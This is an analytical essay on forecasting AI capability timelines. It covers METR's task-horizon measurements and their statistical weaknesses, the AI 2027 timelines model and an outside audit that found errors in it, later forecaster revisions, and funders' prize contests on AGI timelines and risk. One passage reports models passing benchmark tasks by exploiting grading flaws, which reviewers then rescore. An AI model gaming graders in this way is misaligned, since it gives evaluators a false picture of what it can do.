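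These growth rates can be checked against a later model, Opus 4.6. Starting from o3's horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, doubling every 207 days gives about 5 hours ten months later. Doubling every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues calculated from 2024 models, gives about 8 hours. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6. This favours the faster rates, but it's only one model, and the measurement is fragile, as shown below.

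In 2025, METR forecast that AI would reach a one-month horizon around mid-2029, or as early as late 2026 or 2027 if the faster recent trend continued. The paper's introduction gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031, but its discussion ends the range in mid-2030, so it is worth checking which passage a quotation comes from.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, uses the same method to project when AI will reach task horizons of a working week, month and year. It presents these dates as what happens if the trend continues, not as a forecast that AI will replace software products. Its fit excludes every model with a horizon above 16 hours, following METR's guidance that such measurements are unreliable. This is reasonable, but excluding models because they scored highly could make recent growth look slower than it was.

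### What 80% success changes

An AI that fails half the time is of little use for many purposes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in 2025, though both doubled at almost the same rate. METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success therefore adds 3.4 doublings to the one-month forecast, almost as many as lengthening the task from a working month to a working year.

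The 80% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Toby Ord asks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) whether AI success rates fall exponentially as tasks get longer. They would if an AI had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, and its 80% horizon would then be about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours for Opus 4.6. Barry tried several other curves and found that reasonable ones could double the 80% horizons of recent models. Doubling the starting horizon would bring the forecast date forward by one doubling time, or three to seven months.

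Time horizons at higher success rates can't yet be measured reliably. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, which is not credible. In a January 2026 note for METR on common misreadings, Thomas Kwa, lead author of the original paper, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. He also says that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

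### How few tasks are long

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a one-month horizon is more than five times as long as the longest task in the suite.

Barry compared estimates with measured times where METR had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at eight hours could take two hours or thirty. The longest tasks on such a list are probably overestimates, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. That would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Barry's rough correction for this noise gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, but he could not rule out that the right correction was zero or as much as 60%.

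There are so few tasks that a handful can change the result. METR keeps most of its tasks private so that developers can't train on them. When Barry used only the private ones, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons barely changed. The drop came almost entirely from excluding a few public machine-learning tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and the previous Opus model never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry suspects that the model is just good at this kind of task. Starting the extrapolation from 7 hours 11 minutes would delay the projected date of a one-month horizon by two to five months.

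Strangely, improving a model's results on easy tasks can lower its estimated horizon. When Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which it hadn't really done, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep logistic curve gives failure on a trivial task a very low probability, so the fitted curve flattens when the data includes such failures. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Part of the 12-hour estimate therefore comes from the model's mistakes on tasks that take a few minutes.

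Critics had noticed the shortage of tasks before. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, which contained the time horizons of the leading models of 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its models on those topics, perhaps without meaning to game the measurement. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR researchers admitted that the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping acceptable error bars, because good tasks are expensive.

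METR argues that estimating the slope requires much less precision than estimating any one horizon. Horizons have grown about 20,000-fold since 2019, so a twofold error hardly changes the long-run rate. Kwa says he has no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one. METR's argument is good for the seven-month trend but weaker for the 89-day trend, which depends on a few recent models with horizons close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. A colleague of Kwa's has pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged the length of its long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

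### When models outgrew the tasks

By February 2026, METR (2026) was calling the expanded suite "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It could say little more than that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. The uncertainty interval is very wide because hardly any tasks in the suite are long enough to show where such a model starts to fail.

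The June result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even less certain. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the automatic grading instead of doing the work, and METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The two figures are over 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than the distance from Opus 4.6 to a one-month horizon. The lower figure would mean there had been no progress since February, while the higher would mean AI had already passed the one-month target. METR did not consider either figure robust.

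On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and concludes that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

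According to the same summary, the original chart shows task length doubling every four months. The original doubling time was seven months. Four months is close to the 131-day doubling time that METR later calculated for models since 2023. Someone extrapolating from the summary would predict a one-month horizon about ten months earlier than the original rate does, and would wrongly think that six years of data supported the faster rate.

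### A reanalysis by two statisticians

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's public data for 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI based on which systems had solved it, then modeled difficulty as rising along a flexible curve with the time the task takes humans.

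The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 30 minutes is barely harder for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's version was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks it had not been fitted to, mostly because it improved predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

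The steady rise on METR's chart reflects a steady rise in ability at these tasks, including during the fast growth of 2023 and 2024, when models passed through the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into human time. After rescaling, these scores are almost identical to METR's published horizons, because METR's straight line had in effect smoothed over the flat stretch. For the strongest models the different curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis leaves the 12-hour starting point about where it was.

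Extrapolating METR's measurements is less reliable because nobody knows whether the relationship between human time and difficulty stays straight beyond 30 hours. If the curve has another flat stretch between a day and a month, the time horizon could jump past 167 hours with little gain in ability. If the curve steepens there, models could improve as fast as before while the horizon barely moves.

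### Clean tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, and they don't require consulting a colleague. METR itself says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work and that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If that ratio applied generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who already knew the project.

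METR's main reply is that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. If this holds for real work, accounting for messiness delays a forecast by a fixed number of doublings. But even METR's messier tasks were fairly tidy, because a computer had to be able to grade them.

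More recently, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published how often AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates 80% horizons from these data of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

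Part of this gap is a difference in units. Naam accepts that an expert may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. Adjusting for the full tenfold difference leaves only a three- or fourfold gap. His benchmark figures are converted from a general index of AI ability, not taken from METR measurements of the same models. Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 15 months at the 89-day rate.

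Naam's claim about growth is more damaging because it contradicts METR's main reply. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have on METR's trend. The data cover only four months at one company, and OpenAI changed its method between its two reports. But if the pattern continues, the doubling times in the table don't apply to real work.

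### From a month of software work to AGI

If the task lengths METR measures keep growing at one of their past rates, and difficulty keeps rising with length as it has so far, then sometime between early 2027 and spring 2028 AI will have an even chance of completing self-contained, automatically graded software tasks of one working month. Given this forecast, a researcher whose project is mostly well-specified programming might reasonably put off the largest pieces. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, governments should reconsider plans that assume AGI will arrive late.

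Task length may not keep growing at its past rate. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed up growth, and that limits on computing power could slow it. Some forecasters assume that each doubling will take less time than the one before.

Even a perfect forecast of the horizon would not give a date for AGI. Kwa and colleagues took their one-month target partly from the researcher Richard Ngo, who defined a "1-month AGI" as one that outperforms, on *any* task, most knowledgeable people who are given a month to do it. They state that they are forecasting only a one-month horizon on software tasks. In 2025, METR applied its method to other fields and found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Kwa estimated the horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

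To get an AGI date, a forecaster therefore has to assume how long a task AI must be able to do, how reliably, and in what kind of work. Suppose AGI requires 80% success on a month of real work at an AI company, and the starting point is Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026. Reaching a month takes 9.3 doublings, which gives early 2029 if task length doubles every 89 days, early 2030 if it doubles every 131 days, and early 2032 if it doubles every 207 days. Requiring a year of work adds 3.6 doublings, which take between ten months and two years at these rates.

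METR's data can't show which requirement is right. Kwa points out that most month-long jobs involve other people, but no task in METR's suite had the AI work with a person over several exchanges. So there is no agreement on whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace an employee for three years, or could only do a three-year project with a manager checking its work.

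## The AI 2027 timeline model and its outside audit

The model that AI Futures Project released with the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025 used METR's measurements to forecast when AI would outdo the best programmers. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks. In June a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's documentation. Titotal had seen people base life decisions on the forecast. The forecasters conceded several errors and paid titotal for finding them. In December they replaced the model.

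### A forecast of the superhuman coder

The model forecasts when AI companies will have a "superhuman coder", a milestone that should come before AGI (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025, *Timelines Forecast*). A company that had one could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI would not need to be good at choosing which experiments to run. Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project added about a year to get from this milestone to AGI.

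He and Nikola Jurkovic used two methods. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the second method. Each party then adjusted the results for things the model leaves out, such as politics and the economy. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending task length | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
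| Adding up the gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Final forecast | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, earlier than any of the three final medians, though 2027 was still one of the most likely years in the model. According to AI Futures Project, 2027 was also Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI when the team began its first draft in January 2024, but he had moved it to 2028 by publication.

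### Extending the length of tasks

The first method starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten working years on tasks like METR's, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. He expected six months of real work to be enough, but chose a longer horizon because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best in their field. Jurkovic's median for the required horizon was six weeks.

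Lifland and Jurkovic set the doubling time at 4.5 months, between METR's figures of seven months for the period since 2019 and 3.5 months for 2024 onwards. At a constant rate, Lifland's requirement takes 16.3 doublings, or 73 months, and Jurkovic's takes 10 doublings, or 45 months. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' internal models are better than their released ones.

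But they thought a constant rate only about 50% likely. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which they called "superexponential" growth. Their main argument for it was that a person who can do a one-month project needs few extra skills to do a two-month one, whereas going from one day to two is harder. They gave a 10% chance that each doubling would take longer than the one before.

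### Adding up the gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering tasks, on which people work for up to eight hours. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human on these tasks. They then listed what such a system would still lack and guessed how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress.

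| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large existing codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No tests and only vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that interact | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
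| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch's forecasters expected AI to manage month-long projects sooner than the other two did, but their estimates of the other gaps were so much larger that their date came out four or five years later. All three sets of estimates went into the same model, so the difference comes from the forecasters' judgement. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* puts FutureSearch's final forecast a year later still because governments may intervene, and AI companies may stumble or not make a superhuman coder their first priority.

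A critic quoted in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that forecasts like this have a poor record, because people keep finding new gaps after AI closes the old ones. The reply there is that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from AGI, though the warning still deserves attention. The forecasters allow for this problem in the last gap in the table, where FutureSearch's allowance is nearly five times Jurkovic's. No measurement shows which is better.

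### How AI speeds up its own development

Both methods assume that AI increasingly helps researchers to improve AI. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic estimated 5.5 times. The model raises the speed gradually from about 1.1 times at the start to each forecaster's estimate. In the model, half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half.

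When titotal removed this assumption from Lifland's second method, the median came four years later. The speed-up applied to every case, so doublings got shorter over time even in the model's "exponential" case.

### From guesses to a distribution

For each uncertain input, a forecaster gave an 80% interval, and the model turned it into a lognormal distribution. This distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so its median is the geometric mean of the interval's two ends. For example, Lifland's interval for working without tests ran from 0.8 to 45 months, which gives a median of √(0.8 × 45) = 6 months. The average is about 21 months because the distribution has a long tail.

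The simulation runs thousands of times. Each run draws one value for every input, picks one of the three growth patterns according to its probability, and calculates when the superhuman coder arrives. If 30% of the runs reach the milestone by the end of 2027, the model gives it a 30% chance by then. A run that draws a high value for one gap is also likely to draw high values for the others, because the forecasters expected the difficulties to be related. The long tails explain why the intervals in the first table extend past 2050 even though the medians are close to 2027.

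This procedure makes the forecasters' uncertainty explicit, but the smooth curve it produces from 5,000 simulations still depends on a few dozen guesses, which the simulations don't improve.

### Why the starting point hardly matters

The critique's best-known finding concerns the shrinking doubling times. Suppose the first doubling takes d months and each one takes a fraction a less time than the one before. The second takes d(1 − a) months, the third d(1 − a)², and so on. Adding up this geometric series, n doublings take

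d × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a months.

As n grows, (1 − a)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds d/a. If the first doubling takes 5 months and a is 0.1, ten doublings take 33 months, twenty take 44, and a million take less than 50.

With the model's own first doubling time of 4.5 months, the limit is 45 months, so a time horizon growing from March 2025 becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever its starting value. After that date the formula gives no meaningful answer. The next table shows how long it takes to reach Lifland's ten-year requirement from different starting points, before any speed-up from AI research.

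| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 minute | 20.2 | 91 months | 40 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI 60 billion times worse delays the superhuman coder by over 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if it shrinks. A Reddit user tested this by running the simulation with a starting value of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The median moved to 2035 because about half of the runs don't use the shrinking doubling time.

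Lifland answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon this far should also lower the probability of shrinking doubling times, since the argument for them applies mainly to long tasks. That is a fair objection, and nobody believes that AI in 2025 had a horizon of 15 nanoseconds. But the exercise shows that a is the input to check. With a at 5% instead of 10%, the 37 months in the table become 51, and at 15% they become 28. The forecasters gave no reason for choosing 10% and put no uncertainty on it.

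The problem is also much smaller in the method Lifland preferred, because the time horizon has to grow only from about 2.7 hours to about 90 hours, or five doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, all five take 15 months at a constant rate, or 12 months if each is 10% shorter than the one before.

### What the audit found in the code and the graph

Several other problems were differences between what readers saw and what the program did. The documentation shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which predicts that AI will match the best human in 2026. The program never used this curve. Instead, each forecaster had typed in a separate range of dates. titotal first wrote that the documentation left these ranges out, then found them in a table and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume that the simulation used the fitted curve.

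The best-known graph of the forecast did not come from the model. It showed the latest data point at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest models. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Members of the team had compared new AI systems with this graph and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. When Lifland compared the graph with simulations in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, he agreed that it was unrepresentative.

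One of the forecasters' arguments for accelerating growth is evidence against it. They said that companies now release models sooner after training. If older models waited longer for release, the true gaps between generations were longer than the release dates suggest, so recent progress was slower than it looked.

The error with the largest known effect on the forecast date was in how the model accounted for AI speeding up research. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster. Research should run at its normal speed when AI gives no help, but the model had past research running well below that speed.

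The forecasters replied that they had not looked at this section closely and that the speed-up seemed reasonable. In December 2025 they added a correction to the documentation that accounts for the strange result. They had meant to let the *extra* speed grow exponentially, but the program applied the growth to the whole multiplier. Take a multiplier that starts at 1.1 and ends at 8.5. Halfway there, the intended formula gives

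1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87,

but the program calculated

1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06.

When run backwards in time, the intended formula approaches 1, meaning no help from AI, while the formula in the program approaches 0. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that the bug changed the median by about nine months. They don't say who found it, but titotal had described its symptom half a year earlier.

### Whether the model fitted the past

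Most of titotal's curves used the median value of every input, so they only approximate the full simulation. They still showed that the median shrinking-time case, with the research speed-up applied, did not fit METR's measurements from earlier years, though the "exponential" case came closer.

When titotal fitted the shrinking-time formula directly to METR's data, without the research speed-up, the best fit had a first doubling of 4.6 months and a reduction of 8.4%. These values are close to the forecasters' guesses, so the poor fit came largely from adding the speed-up to a curve that already bent upwards.

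Even a good fit would not have shown that the model was right, because METR had only 11 data points and titotal found a second formula, also with three adjustable numbers, that matched them about equally well. By 2030, the first formula gives an infinite time horizon, while the second gives a horizon of a few months. By choosing different curves and ignoring different points, titotal could make the superhuman coder arrive anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

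### The forecasters' reply

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They admitted that the graph was misleading, withdrew the argument about release dates, and accepted that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model. They agreed that the documentation should have said that the model's "exponential" case speeds up and that they had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by judgement. They awarded titotal $500 under a standing offer to pay people who find errors.

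They rejected the broader conclusion and still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They said that Lifland's updated model put the probability at roughly 25% to 40% by the end of that year, and that the chance was above 10% even if doubling times didn't shrink. They argued that AI timelines depend on factors that lack good data, and that leaving these out would be worse than guessing. They described their model as the best available and challenged others to build a better one. At first they didn't expect the critique to move their median much, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

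The forecasters are right to set a higher limit for the RE-Bench curve by judgement, because an unrestricted fit would put the highest possible score near 0.5, while METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. They are also right that a simple extrapolation has hidden assumptions. Extending METR's straight line means assuming that AI's help to researchers doesn't grow and that a task's length measures everything that matters about the task.

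Their challenge is a weaker defence. A critic can show that a model is flawed without building a better one, and the best model of a poorly understood subject may still deserve little weight. Readers in June 2025 also had alternatives, including the FutureSearch forecasters' estimate of 2032, which came from the same model. One commenter pointed out that the presentation had made a forecast based on experienced people's intuitions look like one based on measured trends, which is a different kind of evidence. In December the forecasters added a notice to the documentation saying that the model "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

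However, the forecasters' intuitions did not fully determine the results. Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because he found the second method persuasive. Lifland's final forecast of 2030 was later than either of his model results, partly because he suspected mistakes he had not found. He was right, and readers who used his final forecast instead of his model's were less affected by the bug.

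### The replacement model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) drops the list of gaps and instead extrapolates METR's time horizon as effective compute grows. It divides AI research into coding and "research taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and then improves itself without human help. Unlike its predecessor, the model accounts for the scarcity of computing power for experiments and for ideas getting harder to find.

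For the same milestone, a superhuman coder, the new model gives December 2031 at Lifland's median settings. The old task-length method gave January 2027 with shrinking doubling times. AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
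| Experiments need computing power | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mainly task length | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 of the five years comes from new measurements, which showed that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted. The forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. A reader could therefore have found most of the problem in April 2025, without waiting for new AI systems.

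For some decisions the difference is large. By the date when the old model put the chance of a superhuman coder at 50%, the new one puts it at 9%. If a slow project would be useful only if no superhuman coder had arrived by that date, its value when useful would have to be twice that of the quick alternatives to be worth choosing under the old model, but only 1.1 times under the new one.

The audit's objection about the shape of the curve applied to the new model too. Kokotajlo preferred shrinking doubling times, which put full automation of coding at about 2029. With a constant doubling time and no other change, he got 2034. With a constant doubling time of about four months, the faster pace seen in recent models, he got 2030. Without the list of gaps, the choice of curve mattered more than it had in Lifland's preferred method.

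### How the two forecasters' medians moved

AI Futures Project has published the two men's median dates for AGI, with reasons where they remember them.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
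| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's older forecasts are hard to compare because they are for different milestones. His median fell from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, but the first figure is for human-level AI and the second is for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. In 2023 he was forecasting when AI could do 99% of remote jobs. Changed definitions may explain part of the earlier movement, but they can't explain the five-year change between the two models, because both dates are for the same milestone.

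In May 2025, before titotal's critique appeared, Lifland revised the model after suggestions from a reader named Peter Johnson. The revision delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by 18 months in the first method and 15 in the second. The largest single change, allowing for diminishing returns to research, accounted for 13 of those months in the first method and 8 in the second. Adding uncertainty to the 10% reduction, which addressed one of titotal's complaints, changed the median by only a month.

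In July, Lifland moved his AGI date from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and "downlift", or evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. The timing suggests that the audit contributed to the change, but his record doesn't separate its effect from that of Johnson's suggestions. He later added two more years because of early results from the new model.

Kokotajlo changed his forecast for more varied reasons. In August 2025 he reported a median at the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. In November he said that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. In December he still intuitively favoured earlier dates, but he mostly followed the new model.

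Both men then moved their forecasts back toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. The forecasters had switched to this milestone because they thought it more appropriate, and AI Futures Project describes it as somewhat weaker than a superhuman coder. Part of the difference between Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date and his older forecasts for a superhuman coder therefore comes from the change of milestone rather than a change in his views.

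Kokotajlo had written in December that he had private information favouring earlier dates and expected his next update to be towards them. In theory, a forecaster who expects to raise the probability of an early arrival should raise it at once. Outsiders also can't check private information, so they have less reason to follow this change than one he explains.

### Grading the scenario

The forecasters have also compared *AI 2027* with what has happened since. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures are included and how they are combined. The team had removed predictions that had already come due, for mid-2025 benchmarks and end-of-2025 computing power, so the figure is not a score for 2025 alone.

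An overall percentage doesn't show how some predictions failed. In the scenario, China's government combines the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened. The leading company is also secure against criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the forecasters doubt that any company is. They were furthest off on public attention to AI, which didn't increase in the survey they had chosen, and they wondered whether they should have used a different measure. One reader objected that the survey was more trustworthy than the forecasters' impressions, and another pointed out that public attention doesn't make AI advance faster. That is a good reason to grade public attention separately, but doing so would have been more convincing before the forecasters saw the result.

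At 75% of the scenario's pace, the team expects the automated coder in mid-2027. This implies that the scenario reaches that milestone around the end of 2026. At the same pace, the scenario's superhuman coder would arrive in about November 2027, so the choice of milestone shifts the forecast by around four months.

### The change of method in August 2026

The same update no longer relies mainly on task length. The forecasters now say it's unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that people's views on shrinking doubling times lead to vastly different dates. A year earlier, they had defended the curve with shrinking doubling times against titotal's criticism. The audit had identified both that curve and the guessed time horizon requirement as problems, and the forecasters now give both as reasons for finding another method.

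Their preferred measure is now coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI. Kokotajlo estimates it at 2, expects the part above 1 to double every five months, and thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Going from 1 to 19 takes

5 × log₂(19) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. He got similar dates from time horizons and from the revenue of AI companies, and said that the three methods agreed "independently".

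The three are less independent than that suggests. Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them, and each goes into the same larger model of computing power and research. The update says that he and his colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The update made Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates slightly earlier. As one reader noted, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was by then less than two and a half years away, and the gap between the two dates had not closed.

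The uplift method has only three main inputs, so a reader can test it in a few minutes. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a study that METR, which ran it, considers biased downwards, would put the date in spring 2030. A better measurement of how much AI helps programmers today could therefore move the forecast by more than two years.

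## Paying for checks and building institutions to make them

titotal audited the *AI 2027* model as a volunteer and received $500 afterwards. Two charitable funders had earlier offered outsiders much larger sums to challenge their views about AI. Both were spending heavily on AI safety, so a mistake about timelines could have misdirected a lot of money.

### Two funders that paid outsiders to disagree

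The Future Fund gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 Nick Beckstead, who worked at the fund, published his probabilities for three claims about AI and announced prizes for anyone who could change those probabilities by enough.

| Claim | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
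| AGI by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |
| Catastrophe from losing control of AGI, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |

Beckstead defined AGI as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that transformed the economy as much as such AI would.

Entrants needed strong evidence to win. Raising the probability of AGI by 2043 from 20% to 45% takes evidence about 3.3 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't, and raising it to 75% takes evidence 12 times as likely. Beckstead explained that only large changes would have clear consequences for the fund's work. Outsiders therefore knew which disagreements could affect its grants, but they could not tell this from 80,000 Hours' claim that AGI by 2030 was "plausible".

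He called his numbers fair betting odds and did not claim that a detailed model supported them, but readers could still check whether they were consistent. He gave years near the start of the period about twice as much probability as years near the end of the century, with a steady decline in between. If 60% is spread this way from late 2022 to 2100, just under 20% falls before 2043. The two figures are consistent, though both could still be wrong. He also drew heavily on reports that Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson had written for Open Philanthropy.

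Beckstead recognised that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit a mistake, so he promised a separate panel of superforecasters. They could award at least $200,000 to an entry if they thought the fund had wrongly refused it a large prize. Nobody found out how well this would work, because FTX went bankrupt before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the winners would very probably never receive any money.

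In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a smaller successor to the Future Fund's essay contest, partly so that people who had started essays for the original would still publish them. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered six prizes, worth $225,000 in total, for essays on the probability of AGI by 2043 or of catastrophe if AGI came by 2070. Anonymous employees judged the entries and gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs.

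The judges' own probabilities of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. The Future Fund would have paid $500,000 for an essay that moved Beckstead from 20% to either figure. At 45%, he would only have agreed with someone who already worked at Open Philanthropy. The foundation might have learned a good deal by finding out why its judges disagreed.

Open Philanthropy received 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists the winners:

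- First prizes ($50,000 each): Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish on what interest rates imply about AI timelines, and Quintin Pope on whether human evolution suggests that AI will suddenly become dangerous
- Second prizes ($37,500 each): David Wheaton on whether AI systems will deceive their developers, and Zach Freitas-Groff on estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable cases
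- Third prizes ($25,000 each): Michael Cohen on the safety of AI that imitates people, and Alex Bates on uncertainty in forecasts of AI risk

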